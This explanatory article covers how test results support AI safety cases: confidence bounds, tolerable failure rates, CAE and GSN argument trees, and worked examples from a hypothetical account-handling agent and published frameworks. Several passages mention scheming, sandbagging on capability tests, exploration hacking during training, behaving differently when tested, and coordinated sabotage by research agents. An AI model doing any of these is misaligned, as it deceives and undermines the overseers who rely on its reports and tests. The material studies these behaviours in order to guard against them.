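# Statistical evidence in AI safety cases: how much testing is enough

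## Safety cases and what a test result can say

A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The most widely quoted definition, from the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56, calls for "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that makes a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that the system is safe for a given application in a given environment. *Safety cases at AISI*, from the AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the British government, uses the same wording. Because a safety case covers only the given application and environment, a case for an AI agent that answers billing questions does not carry over to the same agent once it can close accounts.

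*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) stresses that a safety case argues for an outcome, namely that the risk is acceptable. Test reports alone are not enough. A developer who proves that it followed every recommended testing procedure must still explain why those procedures make the system safe enough.

### Where safety cases come from

According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Britain's offshore oil and gas industry followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, its railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham accident, and most recently its high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. Under a safety case, the regulator sets the goal, and the company, which knows the technology best,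 chooses how to meet it and has to defend that choice. Detailed rules tend to fall behind the technology in industries that change fast.

AI changes fast and lacks detailed safety rules. Standards for car electronics and aircraft software specify how much safety work each level of risk requires. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, has no such standard, so developers must work out for themselves how much is enough. A safety case lets each developer argue from its own methods, and Buhl and colleagues expect that writing out the argument will expose gaps in the developer's risk assessment.

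Large developers have adopted safety cases to different degrees. Google DeepMind (2025) committed to releasing a model with certain dangerous capabilities to the general public only after a corporate governance body had approved its safety case. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still calls for a safety case when a model reaches one of the company's "critical capability levels", at which it could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation at an earlier stage, before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", fairly admitting that nobody yet writes them for AI models as rigorously as for aircraft or reactors.

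Governments are interested for a related reason. The companies hold most of the expertise, and officials need some way to check what the companies tell them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes California's frontier AI law, SB 53, as a system in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies get the power to verify their assertions.

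Safety cases have critics, including some of their supporters. Habli and colleagues concede that robust evidence for their effectiveness is lacking, and that without the right attitude they can become a paperwork exercise. The review of the fatal crash of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006 highlighted this danger. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object to the way AI researchers have borrowed the method. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, whereas AI safety cases rely on the developer's failure to find problems at the end. The objection applies most strongly to a case whose main evidence is a set of test results. The tests still have some value, but whoever writes the case has to be exact about how much they support.

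### Claim, argument, evidence

A hypothetical operator uses an AI agent to handle 1,000,000 customer-account tasks a month, such as changing addresses, issuing refunds and merging duplicate accounts. A serious failure is an irreversible harmful action, such as deleting a customer's records. The operator tolerates up to ten serious failures a month. It has run the agent on 30,000 test tasks and observed no serious failures.

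The *claim* is what the case sets out to establish, which here is that the agent will fail seriously on no more than 1 task in 100,000 in service, with the tools and permissions it will have there. The *evidence* is the record of the 30,000 test tasks. The *argument* explains why that record supports the claim. The argument is easy to skip because a large clean test looks persuasive next to a modest claim. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) treats this as the main danger, because the claim and evidence together give the appearance of assurance although nobody has examined the inference between them.

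Each step of the argument holds only under certain conditions, and a *side claim* is an extra premise that states them. The operator needs one side claim that the agent had the same permissions in the test as it will have in service, and another that the checking software would have detected a deleted record. A *defeater* is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence, or a step in the argument. For example, an engineer might discover that the test accounts were read-only copies, on which the delete command had no effect and left no trace. The 30,000 results would be unchanged, but they would no longer be evidence about deletion.

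A clean test, one with no observed failures, is especially open to defeaters of this kind, because a test that could not have caught the failure produces the same record as a test of a safe system. Developers ask red teams to break a system's safeguards. According to the AI Security Institute, a red team's lack of success counts as evidence only if there is a positive argument that the team had the skill and incentive to succeed. Barrett and colleagues want people outside the company to look for defeaters, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

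### Cannot, is prevented, will not

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sorted the arguments open to an AI developer into kinds that most later work has kept. An *inability* argument holds that the system could not do the harm in any realistic setting, even with no safeguards around it. A *control* argument holds that measures such as monitoring or restricted access prevent the system from doing the harm. A *trustworthiness* argument holds that the system could do the harm and will not, because it reliably behaves as intended. (Clymer and colleagues add deference, for much more powerful systems, where people would rely on the judgement of credible AI advisers.)

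The choice of argument determines what a test has to show. For an inability argument, testers must try hard to get the model to show the dangerous capability, and Clymer and colleagues would have them train the model on the dangerous task before concluding that it cannot do it. The operator cannot use this argument, because its agent has a command that deletes records. If a member of staff had to approve every deletion, the operator could argue from control, and would have to test the agent and the approver together. As things stand, the operator is arguing from trustworthiness, and its 30,000 tasks are a sample of how the agent behaves when nothing stops it.

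### The rate, the bound and the argument

People who discuss a result like the operator's often run three quantities together.

The *failure rate* is the probability that the system fails, in a defined way, on one trial drawn from a stated distribution. A *trial* is one independent run of the test. Here each trial is a task, but elsewhere it might be a single prompt or a whole testing campaign, and a failure rate means very little unless the unit is given. The rate depends on the agent and on the mix of tasks, and nobody observes it directly. The operator's limit of ten serious failures a month, read as an average, gives a *tolerable failure rate* of 1 in 100,000, the highest rate at which the deployment would still count as safe enough. A test with no failures does not establish that the agent meets this limit. An agent that failed on 1 task in 20,000 would cause fifty serious failures a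 month, yet it would still have about a 22% chance of completing 30,000 independent test tasks without a failure.

*Confidence that the rate lies below a bound* is a property of the calculation that produces the bound. From the test result, the operator computes an *upper confidence bound*, using a procedure that, at 95% confidence, places the bound below the true failure rate at most 5% of the time. For 30,000 tasks without a failure, the bound is about 1 in 10,000, ten times the tolerable rate. Everything up to that bound is *residual error*, failure that the evidence has not ruled out. The 95% is not the probability that this particular agent fails less often than 1 task in 10,000. Calculating that probability also requires a *prior*, which is a probability that someone assigns to each possible failure rate before counting the test results. Two people with different priors can get different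 probabilities from the same test without either making an arithmetic mistake.

*Confidence that the whole argument is right* covers the calculation's assumptions that the trials were independent, that they came from the stated distribution, and that someone would have noticed a failure. With the read-only accounts, the bound is calculated correctly but the case is worthless. Barrett and colleagues explain the difference using a weather forecaster who predicts sun all day tomorrow. If such forecasts have been wrong 1 time in 20, the forecaster can report 95% confidence in the forecast, based on that track record. The forecast itself is a separate statement about tomorrow's weather and may include its own probability. An operator who announces "95% confidence that the agent is safe" has probably taken the figure from the bound and applied it to the whole argument, for which nobody has calculated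 a figure.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that its models were unable to scheme, that is, to pursue aims of their own while hiding them from the people in charge. For each claim, the reviewers asked whether the evidence was more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They judged a model's performance on the tests separately from how far that performance carries over to deployment. On situational awareness, a model's grasp of its own circumstances, the paper reports "moderate confirmation" of the narrow claim that current models do not reliably display the particular behaviours that the test suite measures. This falls well short of showing that the models could not scheme in deployment, and test results alone seldom show much more.

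*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proposes reporting every result alongside the claim it supports. The operator would report that it saw no serious failure in 30,000 tasks, which supports, at 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 1 in 10,000 on tasks of the kind tested. This wording is much harder to misuse than "30,000 tests passed", though it sounds less impressive.

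### Deductive and inductive steps

In a *deductive step*, the conclusion must be true if the premises are true. If every shop in a street closes on Sundays, and the bakery is in that street, then the bakery closes on Sundays. In an *inductive step*, the premises make the conclusion probable without guaranteeing it. The bakery has had bread by eight on each of the last hundred mornings, so it will probably have bread by eight tomorrow, though the baker may fall ill.

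The operator's argument has both deductive and inductive steps. If the agent's failure rate in use is at most 1 in 100,000, and it handles 1,000,000 tasks a month, then the expected number of serious failures is at most ten a month. This step is deductive, so anyone who disputes the conclusion has to dispute a premise. The step from 30,000 clean tasks to millions of untested ones is inductive, however careful the testing. Barrett and colleagues give inductive steps as one reason why even a well-supported case leaves some doubt, and safety engineers disagree about how far up the argument such steps should be allowed.

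### Test tasks and real tasks

Every failure rate depends on the mix of cases. The *test distribution* is the set of probabilities with which different cases appear in the test, and the *deployment distribution* is the same for real use. Suppose the operator's agent destroys records only when it merges two accounts, and then only once in 4,000 merges. If merges make up 2% of the test tasks, the failure rate in the test is 1 in 200,000, half the tolerable rate. If they make up 10% of real tasks, the same agent's failure rate in use is 1 in 40,000, or twenty-five serious failures a month. The 30,000-task test would include only 600 merges, so it would most likely show no serious failures.

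Such mismatches are common. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) observes that test cases often exist before anyone has modelled the conditions of use, and that they do not follow the modelled distribution. It proposes sorting the cases into classes and re-weighting the results. Clymer and colleagues see two ways such mismatches threaten any trustworthiness argument. One is *distribution shift*, a difference between the setting of the test and the setting of use, for example when users try harder to break a system than its testers did. The other is *black swans*, inputs too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear in deployment. At a million tasks a month, an input that occurs once in 200,000 tasks will occur about five times a month on average, but a test of 30,000 tasks will probably miss it.

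A safety case needs a *linking assumption*, a stated premise that connects the failure rate in the test to the failure rate in use. The simplest is that the operator drew its test tasks at random from the same stream of tasks that the agent will face. Checking this assumption requires evidence about the business and its customers, which the test results don't provide.

### The order of work

A safety case's author does best to start with the claim, and to specify the failure, rate, confidence and setting before seeing any results, since a claim chosen afterwards is easy to adjust to fit the data. The author then lays out the argument, because the side claims determine what the test must be like. If the operator had written down that the agent must have live permissions, somebody would probably have checked the accounts before running 30,000 tasks on them. After running the test, the author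 defends the assumption linking it to real use with facts about the deployment. Other evidence has to cover what testing cannot, which for the operator is the gap between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Finally, someone judges the whole case, preferably someone who did not write it. Buhl and colleagues recommend that this reader start by assuming the system is unsafe.

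## Choosing the failure rate and the confidence to claim

The operator's tolerable failure rate of 1 in 100,000 comes from dividing ten serious failures by 1,000,000 tasks. The limit of ten is a judgement about how much harm customers should have to put up with, and testing cannot supply it. One way to set the limit is to look at what the AI system replaces. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) observes that people often infer an AI system's safety by comparison ("no worse than baseline"), and that the baseline is often a human or automated system that was never formally certified. If the operator's human staff used to destroy about ten customers' records a month, the limit of ten has a precedent, but it may still be too high, since nobody had to justify the old figure.

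### From tolerable harm to a rate per trial

The division gives the failure rate at which serious failures average ten a month. If tasks are independent, an agent that fails on exactly 1 task in 100,000 will cause more than ten serious failures in about 42% of months. If the managers meant ten as a ceiling, to be exceeded in no more than one month in twenty, the tolerable rate is about 1 in 162,000.

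The tolerable failure rate also depends on the workload. If the business grows to 5,000,000 tasks a month and still tolerates only ten serious failures, the tolerable rate drops to 1 in 500,000, even though the agent is the same. If a safety case states a rate without a volume, the number of failures it permits grows with the number of tasks.

The tolerated failure rate and the test must use the same unit. If the agent takes twenty actions per task, 1 failure in 100,000 tasks is 1 in 2,000,000 actions, and an operator who confuses the two is wrong by a factor of twenty. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 has this kind of problem. It reported that 4 of 328 test prompts had drawn a response more harmful than a standard refusal, but the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. Users receive individual responses, but according to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and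 Cannot Prove*, nobody can recover the rate per response from what Anthropic published.

A plain failure rate counts every failure equally, however severe. Suppose most serious failures destroy one customer's records, but a badly formed command can destroy the records of 1,000 customers at once. If the operator can tolerate ten customers losing their records each month, the badly formed command has to occur on fewer than 1 task in 100 million, even if nothing else goes wrong. It makes more sense to set a separate rate for each grade of severity and divide the ten customers a month among them.

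Correlated failures can concentrate losses in a few months without changing the average. Suppose a software update makes the agent mishandle every merge for an afternoon and destroy 1,000 records. An average limit of ten records a month would allow this once every hundred months, provided no records were lost in the other ninety-nine. An operator that can cope with losing ten customers' records a month may not survive losing a thousand in a day, so it needs to limit how often batches of failures occur as well as the average. AI agents are more exposed to this risk than a department of clerks because every copy of the agent runs on the same model and shares its faults.

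### When one bad action is enough

In 2021 the AI researcher Paul Christiano distinguished low-stakes from high-stakes settings, and *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) bases its safety case on this distinction. In a high-stakes setting a single action can cause serious harm, whereas in a low-stakes setting a few bad actions cannot do so by themselves, so what matters is how the system behaves on average. A setting is low-stakes if the most harm any one decision can do, multiplied by the number of decisions the system makes before its developers can retrain it, is small compared with everything at stake.

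Buhl and colleagues use the example of an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might try to sabotage it. The agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as twelve hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. Z is the smallest number of bad actions that would amount to sabotage. Buhl and colleagues assume pessimistically that every error is as harmful as it can be. The case holds if an agent with the claimed error rate is very unlikely to take Z bad actions before the reset.

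The operator can do the same calculation. Suppose thirty serious failures in a month would ruin the company. An agent that fails independently on 1 task in 100,000 has about a 1 in 4 million chance of reaching thirty. If a single serious failure were enough to ruin the company, the same agent would almost certainly ruin it in the first month. Keeping the chance of ruin to 1 in 1,000 a month would require a failure rate of 1 in a billion.

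In principle, then, a small enough average failure rate can describe a high-stakes setting too, but no feasible test is large enough to establish a failure rate near 1 in a billion. The average also mostly reflects ordinary tasks. An agent might behave perfectly except in one situation, arising once in ten million tasks, where it always deletes the entire customer database. Its failure rate of 1 in 10 million would be a hundred times lower than the operator requires, but it would probably destroy the company within a year.

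A system that causes harm deliberately is worse, because it can choose when to do so. Buhl and colleagues worry that separate runs of their research agent might coordinate, because they all use the same model, and that errors would then add up despite the resets. Their argument also relies on continual retraining, which doesn't help if the first bad action has already done the damage. They accept that the case fails in high-stakes settings, and that the most dangerous superhuman systems will probably be in such settings.

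Changing the deployment setting is often easier than proving a tiny failure rate. The operator could stop the agent from deleting more than one record at a time, or keep backups that the agent cannot reach. With working backups, a deletion can be reversed, so it is no longer a serious failure.

### What is left of the claim after doubt

Suppose an engineer is 95% sure that the agent fails on no more than 1 task in 100,000. This is a degree of belief, which an upper confidence bound cannot simply replace. How safe should the engineer think the next task is?

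Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, worked out the worst answer compatible with such a statement. Let y be the claimed failure rate and x the doubt, here 5%, that the true rate is below y. The engineer has said nothing else, so a pessimist may arrange the remaining beliefs as badly as possible. With probability 1 − x the claim is true, and the worst rate it allows is y itself. With probability x the claim is false, and the worst possibility is an agent that fails every time. The chance of failure on the next task is therefore at most

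(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy.

With x at 0.05 and y at 0.00001, this comes to about 5%. Over a month of 1,000,000 tasks, the expected number of serious failures could be as high as 50,000. Claiming a rate of 1 in 100 million with the same confidence would barely lower the 5%, because nearly all of it comes from the doubt, x. To guarantee 1 in 100,000 this way, the engineer could claim a rate of 1 in 1,000,000, but would have to be 99.9991% sure of it.

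Bishop and colleagues themselves consider this too conservative to be of much practical use, and they supply the reply. The worst case puts all the doubt on certain failure, and an agent that was certain to fail would have failed on the first test task. After a clean test, the pessimist has to put the doubt on some lower rate, high enough to do harm and low enough for the agent to have had a fair chance of passing. If the engineer was 95% sure of 1 in 100,000 before the operator's 30,000 clean tasks, the worst case afterwards is about 1 in 94,000, or between ten and eleven serious failures a month. (Safety engineers call this kind of reasoning conservative Bayesian inference.)

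This is a large improvement on 5%, but only part of it comes from the test. The engineer had to be 95% sure beforehand, for reasons such as the agent's design or its limited permissions, and someone who doubts those reasons will not accept the result. More testing of the same kind would also never bring the worst case below 1 in 100,000, because the engineer has stated no belief about lower rates.

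The reply also works only against doubts that a clean test could have settled. Suppose one percentage point of the engineer's 5% came from a suspicion that the test accounts were read-only copies. If they were, an agent that tries to delete everything would still pass all 30,000 tasks, so the pessimist can keep assigning that percentage point to certain failure. The worst case is then more than 1%, or over 10,000 serious failures a month. An hour spent checking the accounts would strengthen the claim more than running another 30,000 tasks.

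### Letting costs set the threshold

People usually choose 95% confidence by convention, and nothing about the operator's business makes it the right level. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* proposes starting instead from the loss each mistake would cause. Let L be the loss from releasing a dangerous system divided by the loss from delaying a safe one. Releasing is the better choice when the probability of danger times the first loss is no more than the probability of safety times the second. Equivalently, the odds of danger after the test must be no more than 1/L.

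The odds after the test are the prior odds multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the test result if the system is dangerous divided by its probability if the system is safe. The operator should therefore release the agent only if

likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / (L × prior odds of danger).

Suppose releasing a dangerous agent would cost $10 million and a needless delay would cost $100,000, so L is 100. If the operator starts with even odds, the threshold is 0.01, which means a dangerous agent must be at most one hundredth as likely as a safe one to produce the result.

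To compute the ratio, the operator has to define "dangerous" and "safe" as failure rates. Suppose a dangerous agent fails seriously on 1 task in 10,000 and a safe one on 1 in 100,000. The dangerous agent has about a 5% chance of completing 30,000 tasks without a serious failure, and the safe one about 74%. The ratio is 0.067, which is above the threshold, and the expected loss from releasing the agent would be almost seven times that from waiting. If a design review had already reduced the odds of danger to 1 to 10, the threshold would be 0.1 and the same test would be enough to justify release.

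The answer is sensitive to these choices. If the operator also counts an agent that fails on 1 task in 20,000 as dangerous, the ratio for that agent is 0.30, and the test fails either way. The safety case should therefore state the prior odds and the failure rate that counts as dangerous alongside the threshold, and explain who bears the losses. Customers bear much of the harm from lost records, while the operator bears nearly all the losses from a delay, so an operator that counts only its own losses will set L too low.

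For very harmful failures, testing may be unable to meet the threshold, because of the same problem as with the read-only accounts. If there is a 1% chance that the test would show no failures whatever the agent did, the likelihood ratio cannot fall below about 0.01. With L at 10,000 and even odds, the threshold is 0.0001, so no number of test tasks will be enough.

### Numbers for reactors and aircraft

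The nuclear industry has found it hard to choose both the failure rate and the confidence to claim. In the early 1990s, the software in the primary protection system of Britain's Sizewell B reactor had a target of no more than 1 failure in 10,000 demands (occasions on which the system has to act). According to Bishop and colleagues, the experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the plant's overall safety case then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a stronger reliability claim could be made for a simpler hardware backup. Regulators accepted the new figure because of the quality of the development process and extensive analysis of the code, and later testing supported it with high confidence.

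The operator can do the same. Its 30,000 clean tasks support a failure rate of about 1 in 10,000. If an independent check stopped nine out of ten harmful deletions, that rate would be good enough for the agent alone. The operator would then have to show that the check stops nine in ten, including the deletions that look most reasonable.

Other industries set much lower figures. Bishop and colleagues cite a requirement of 1 failure in a billion hours for certain flight-critical aircraft electronics, which they call controversial, and a reported figure of 1 in a trillion hours for some railway signalling. They doubt that anyone can ever justify high confidence in such rates.

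Even at Sizewell, where the claim was a modest one of 1 failure in 1,000 demands, Bishop and colleagues found no clear answer to how confident the assessors had been in it or how confident the regulator needed to be. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, attaches failure rates to its levels of safety but gives no guidance on how confident to be that a system meets them. British nuclear advisers had discussed a principle that confidence should be as high as reasonably practicable, but nobody had adopted it as a formal requirement when Bishop and colleagues wrote.

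### Words for AI

AI developers mostly set their thresholds in words. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December, includes a threshold for models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to produce chemical or biological weapons. Under the policy, a developer of such a model "should make a strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. The policy gives no acceptable failure rate or confidence level. Anthropic says AI is changing too fast for it to specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which protections will be enough.

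Anthropic also grades its risks in words. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) rates hidden and severe misalignment, in which a model has harmful aims its developers have not discovered, as "very unlikely", and the expected harm from known misalignment as "low". SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reported that the company had raised one of its grades from "very low" to "low" after security incidents involving its models. An outsider cannot tell from these grades whether Anthropic thinks the risk went up by half or tenfold.

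OpenAI's approach is similar. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with "Critical" capability could open up unprecedented ones. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical capability in its model Astra. A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that OpenAI does not specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work, and so has not committed itself to much.

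Regulation has not settled which failure rate or confidence level to use. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as published in July 2025, prescribes neither, and companies define and justify their own criteria for accepting a risk, normally as measurable tiers of capability. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to show how its practices align with the code and with California's law, but kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, company frameworks of this kind served as a foundation for the AI laws of California, New York and the EU.

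### Should AI developers set numbers?

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which independent experts grade AI companies for a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, says that company frameworks "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds". It recommends measurable thresholds to OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and urges Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. If a company fixes a number in advance, outsiders can check whether the company has met it, and testers can work out beforehand whether their test could be large enough. Anthropic concedes part of this argument, acknowledging in its policy that one company's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

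The case against numbers is strongest for rare catastrophes. Nobody knows how often a well-funded group would try to build a biological weapon with a model's help, so it is hard even to define a trial. Any figure would come mainly from expert opinion, and Bishop and colleagues point out that experts are very poor at estimating extreme probabilities. A figure that testing can't demonstrate may also become a formality. Bishop and colleagues ask how much confidence a regulator should have in a rate of 1 failure in a billion hours when the evidence is that the manufacturer followed the guidelines.

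Numerical thresholds also require judgement. One of Anthropic's thresholds is met when AI-assisted research doubles the pace of AI progress, and its policy allows it to count an expected doubling as well as an observed one. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible, since one concerns the company's overall progress and the other a single model, but an outsider could not have derived either from the twofold threshold alone. Anthropic (2026) had already admitted in February that ruling out an earlier version of the threshold took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

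These objections are weak for a deployment like the operator's, where failures can be counted and the monthly volume is known, so such an operator should set numbers. For catastrophic risks, a required failure rate may well be false precision, but a developer that calls such an outcome "very unlikely" presumably has a range of probabilities in mind and could state it alongside the words.

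## Laying out the argument from tests to safety

In a long safety case written as prose, a reader cannot easily tell which sentence supports which. Safety engineers therefore usually draw the argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. They mostly use one of two notations, Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) or Goal Structuring Notation (GSN).

### Two notations

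CAE diagrams show claims as ovals, evidence as boxes and the arguments that link them as parallelograms. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote CAE templates for autonomous systems, list five kinds of argument that recur in real safety cases:

- Decomposition divides a claim into parts, for example into separate claims about refunds, merges and address changes.
- Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about an equivalent thing, such as the agent in the test for the agent in service.
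- Concretion makes a vague term precise, so that "tolerable harm" becomes "at most ten serious failures a month on average".
- Calculation or proof works out a value, such as the monthly number of failures from the failure rate and the workload.
- Evidence incorporation attaches a piece of evidence to a claim that it supports directly.

Each of these steps needs a side claim. Bloomfield and colleagues often leave side claims out of their diagrams to save space, but warn that they must be stated and justified in a real case. In a case based on test results, the side claim for the substitution step usually matters most, because it contains the linking assumption.

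GSN calls claims "goals", arguments "strategies" and evidence items "solutions". It also has separate symbols for context, assumptions and justifications. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) uses an insulin pump to show what the context symbol is for. The top goal is that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use". Three context notes specify which pump this is, what counts as routine use, and what "adequately safe" means (every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable). The strategy is to work through the hazard log, a running record of the ways the pump could harm someone. The log has three entries (low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection), so the top goal has three goals beneath it.

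GSN is well established in safety engineering. Feakins and colleagues cite a 2014 finding that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case written in GSN. AI researchers have mostly chosen CAE, which has fewer symbols for newcomers to learn. An indented list can hold the same information as either diagram and is easier to edit.

### The operator's argument in full

The operator's top claim is that the agent causes customers no more than tolerable harm while handling 1,000,000 tasks a month with its current tools and permissions. The side claim is that the top claim is true if the following five claims are true.

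1. The operator has defined and scored serious failures correctly.
   - The written definition of an irreversible harmful action is clear enough to apply. *Evidence: two people score the same sample of tasks separately and agree.*
   - The checking software detects every such action. *Evidence: engineers delete records on purpose, and the software reports each deletion.*
2. On tasks like those in the test, serious failures occur on at most 1 task in 100,000.
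   - The agent fails on at most 1 task in 10,000, at 95% confidence. *Evidence: 30,000 test tasks without a serious failure.*
   - The test tasks were independent. *Evidence: logs show that engineers reset the accounts and the agent's memory after each task.*
   - Something other than the test brings the figure down to 1 in 100,000. *Evidence: none yet.*
3. The failure rate in service is no higher than in the test.
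   - The operator drew the test tasks at random from the tasks that customers send. *Evidence: the sampling record.*
   - The agent had the same tools and permissions in the test as in service. *Evidence: a comparison of the two configurations.*
   - The agent behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. *Evidence: none yet.*
4. The system and its workload will not change.
   - The model, its instructions and its tools stay as they were in the test. *Evidence: a contract with the supplier that fixes the model version.*
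   - The workload stays at or below 1,000,000 tasks a month. *Evidence: a cap in the software.*
   - Any change leads to a new test before release. *Evidence: the release procedure and a record that staff follow it.*
5. The operator has considered enough of the harm that the agent could do.
   - The definition of a serious failure covers every kind of harm that matters. *Evidence: an analysis of what could go wrong with each command.*
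   - No single failure is much worse than losing one customer's records. *Evidence: a limit on how many records one command can change.*
   - Ten such failures a month are tolerable. *Evidence: a decision by named managers, with their reasons.*

The 30,000 results support only one of the fourteen lower-level statements, the one about 1 task in 10,000. The rest need evidence from engineering records, contracts, the business and its managers. The last of them is a judgement about what customers should have to accept, which evidence can inform but not settle. (Supporters of natural language deductivism would want every step above the evidence worded so that it is deductive.)

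Two statements have no evidence. A writer could easily hide the first gap by wording claim 2 as "the failure rate in the test is very low", which the results support. With the figure of 1 in 100,000 in the claim, readers can see the gap.

The claims also depend on each other. Suppose the checking software compares the customer database before and after each task. It will catch a deleted record but miss an email that sends one customer's bank statement to another, which is also harmful and impossible to undo. The operator would discover this kind of failure while working on claim 5. Doing that work first saves effort, because otherwise the operator would have to go back and change the scoring under claim 1, and probably repeat the test.

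Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish two kinds of defeater, which belong in different places on the list. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false. For example, if a customer in a small pilot permanently lost records, that would count against the top claim. An *undercutting* defeater, such as the read-only test accounts, is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, which may still be true. After a clean test, most of the defeaters worth looking for are undercutting ones, because the test produced no failures.

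### An error rate from training

The safety case sketch based on debate, by Buhl and colleagues, has a similar structure to the operator's argument but gets its error rate from theory. During training, two AI systems debate the answer to a question, a simulated human judge picks the winner, and the training process rewards it. The sketch then makes four claims about the research agent that this produces:

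1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game, in which neither debater could do much better by playing differently.
2. At any such equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate will not drift past a slightly higher limit in use, because the developers keep training the agent (online training).
4. The setting can tolerate errors at that rate.

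The third claim corresponds to the operator's claims about real use and about change, and the fourth to its claim about harm. The big difference is in the first two. The operator can lower its bound only by running more tasks. A mathematical proof about the debate game does not have that limit, but it does not apply to an agent whose training never reached the equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues think the main threat is *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying a strategy that would earn a high reward, so that training never reinforces it. They say they do not yet know how to rule this out.

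The second claim also needs more than a proof. Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary computation that would follow every argument and counterargument to its end and ask a judge about each, which would take far too much computing power to run. They would have to prove that debate gives nearly the same answers as this computation, and then argue that those answers are mostly true. Whether the answers are true depends on the judges. Their random mistakes should average out over training, but a bias they share will not. The operator has the same problem if its checking software always overlooks a particular kind of damage.

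Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. Where they have no evidence for a claim, they leave its evidence box empty, which makes the gaps unusually easy to see.

### A case that a model is not capable enough

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) lays out an inability argument about cyberattacks. It first divides the attacks a model might assist into conventional and novel ones. For conventional attacks, it describes routes to harm, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In its main example, someone with technical knowledge but no security expertise uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. Developers would concentrate on the easiest routes, because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

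Nobody can run such an attack as a test, so Goemans and colleagues substitute "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver must find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. They judge the model safe if it cannot raise the non-expert's performance to the level of a more skilled attacker, such as a cybersecurity apprentice. This result counts only if the evaluators tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities and the model was not *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming.

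As in the operator's case, the test scores support a claim near the bottom of the tree. Most of the argument is about why a model that fails at these exercises would also fail at real attacks. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* points out that people make this argument implicitly whenever they use capability tests to show that a system is safe. Writing it out makes it easier to see where people disagree. For instance, one defeater that Goemans and colleagues list is that evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks the model does badly.

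The template contains no tolerable failure rate. Goemans and colleagues state the risk threshold in words because, they argue, nobody can yet evaluate a numerical one reliably, and tying test scores to a number would suggest a rigour that does not exist. They also treat each claim as true or false, though they would like later work to assign probabilities and carry them up the tree. Leaving out numbers is reasonable for national infrastructure, but the operator has less reason to do so because it can count deleted records.

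An inability argument gets weaker as the model improves. The AI Security Institute accepts that doubts about the tasks, the threshold and possible sandbagging matter more as scores approach the threshold. Once a developer can no longer rule out a dangerous capability, as with OpenAI's Astra, it has to base its safety argument on safeguards or the model's behaviour.

### A score of 0.18 under a threshold of 0.25

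Lee and colleagues published a more general method for constructing safety cases in January 2026. They reviewed 112 studies, sorted claims, arguments and evidence into types, and combined these into reusable patterns, including one for systems that have to meet a numerical threshold. In their example of statistical reasoning, testing and field data give a new AI system for analysing processes an estimated risk score of 0.18. The system is acceptable because this score is below the organisation's threshold of 0.25.

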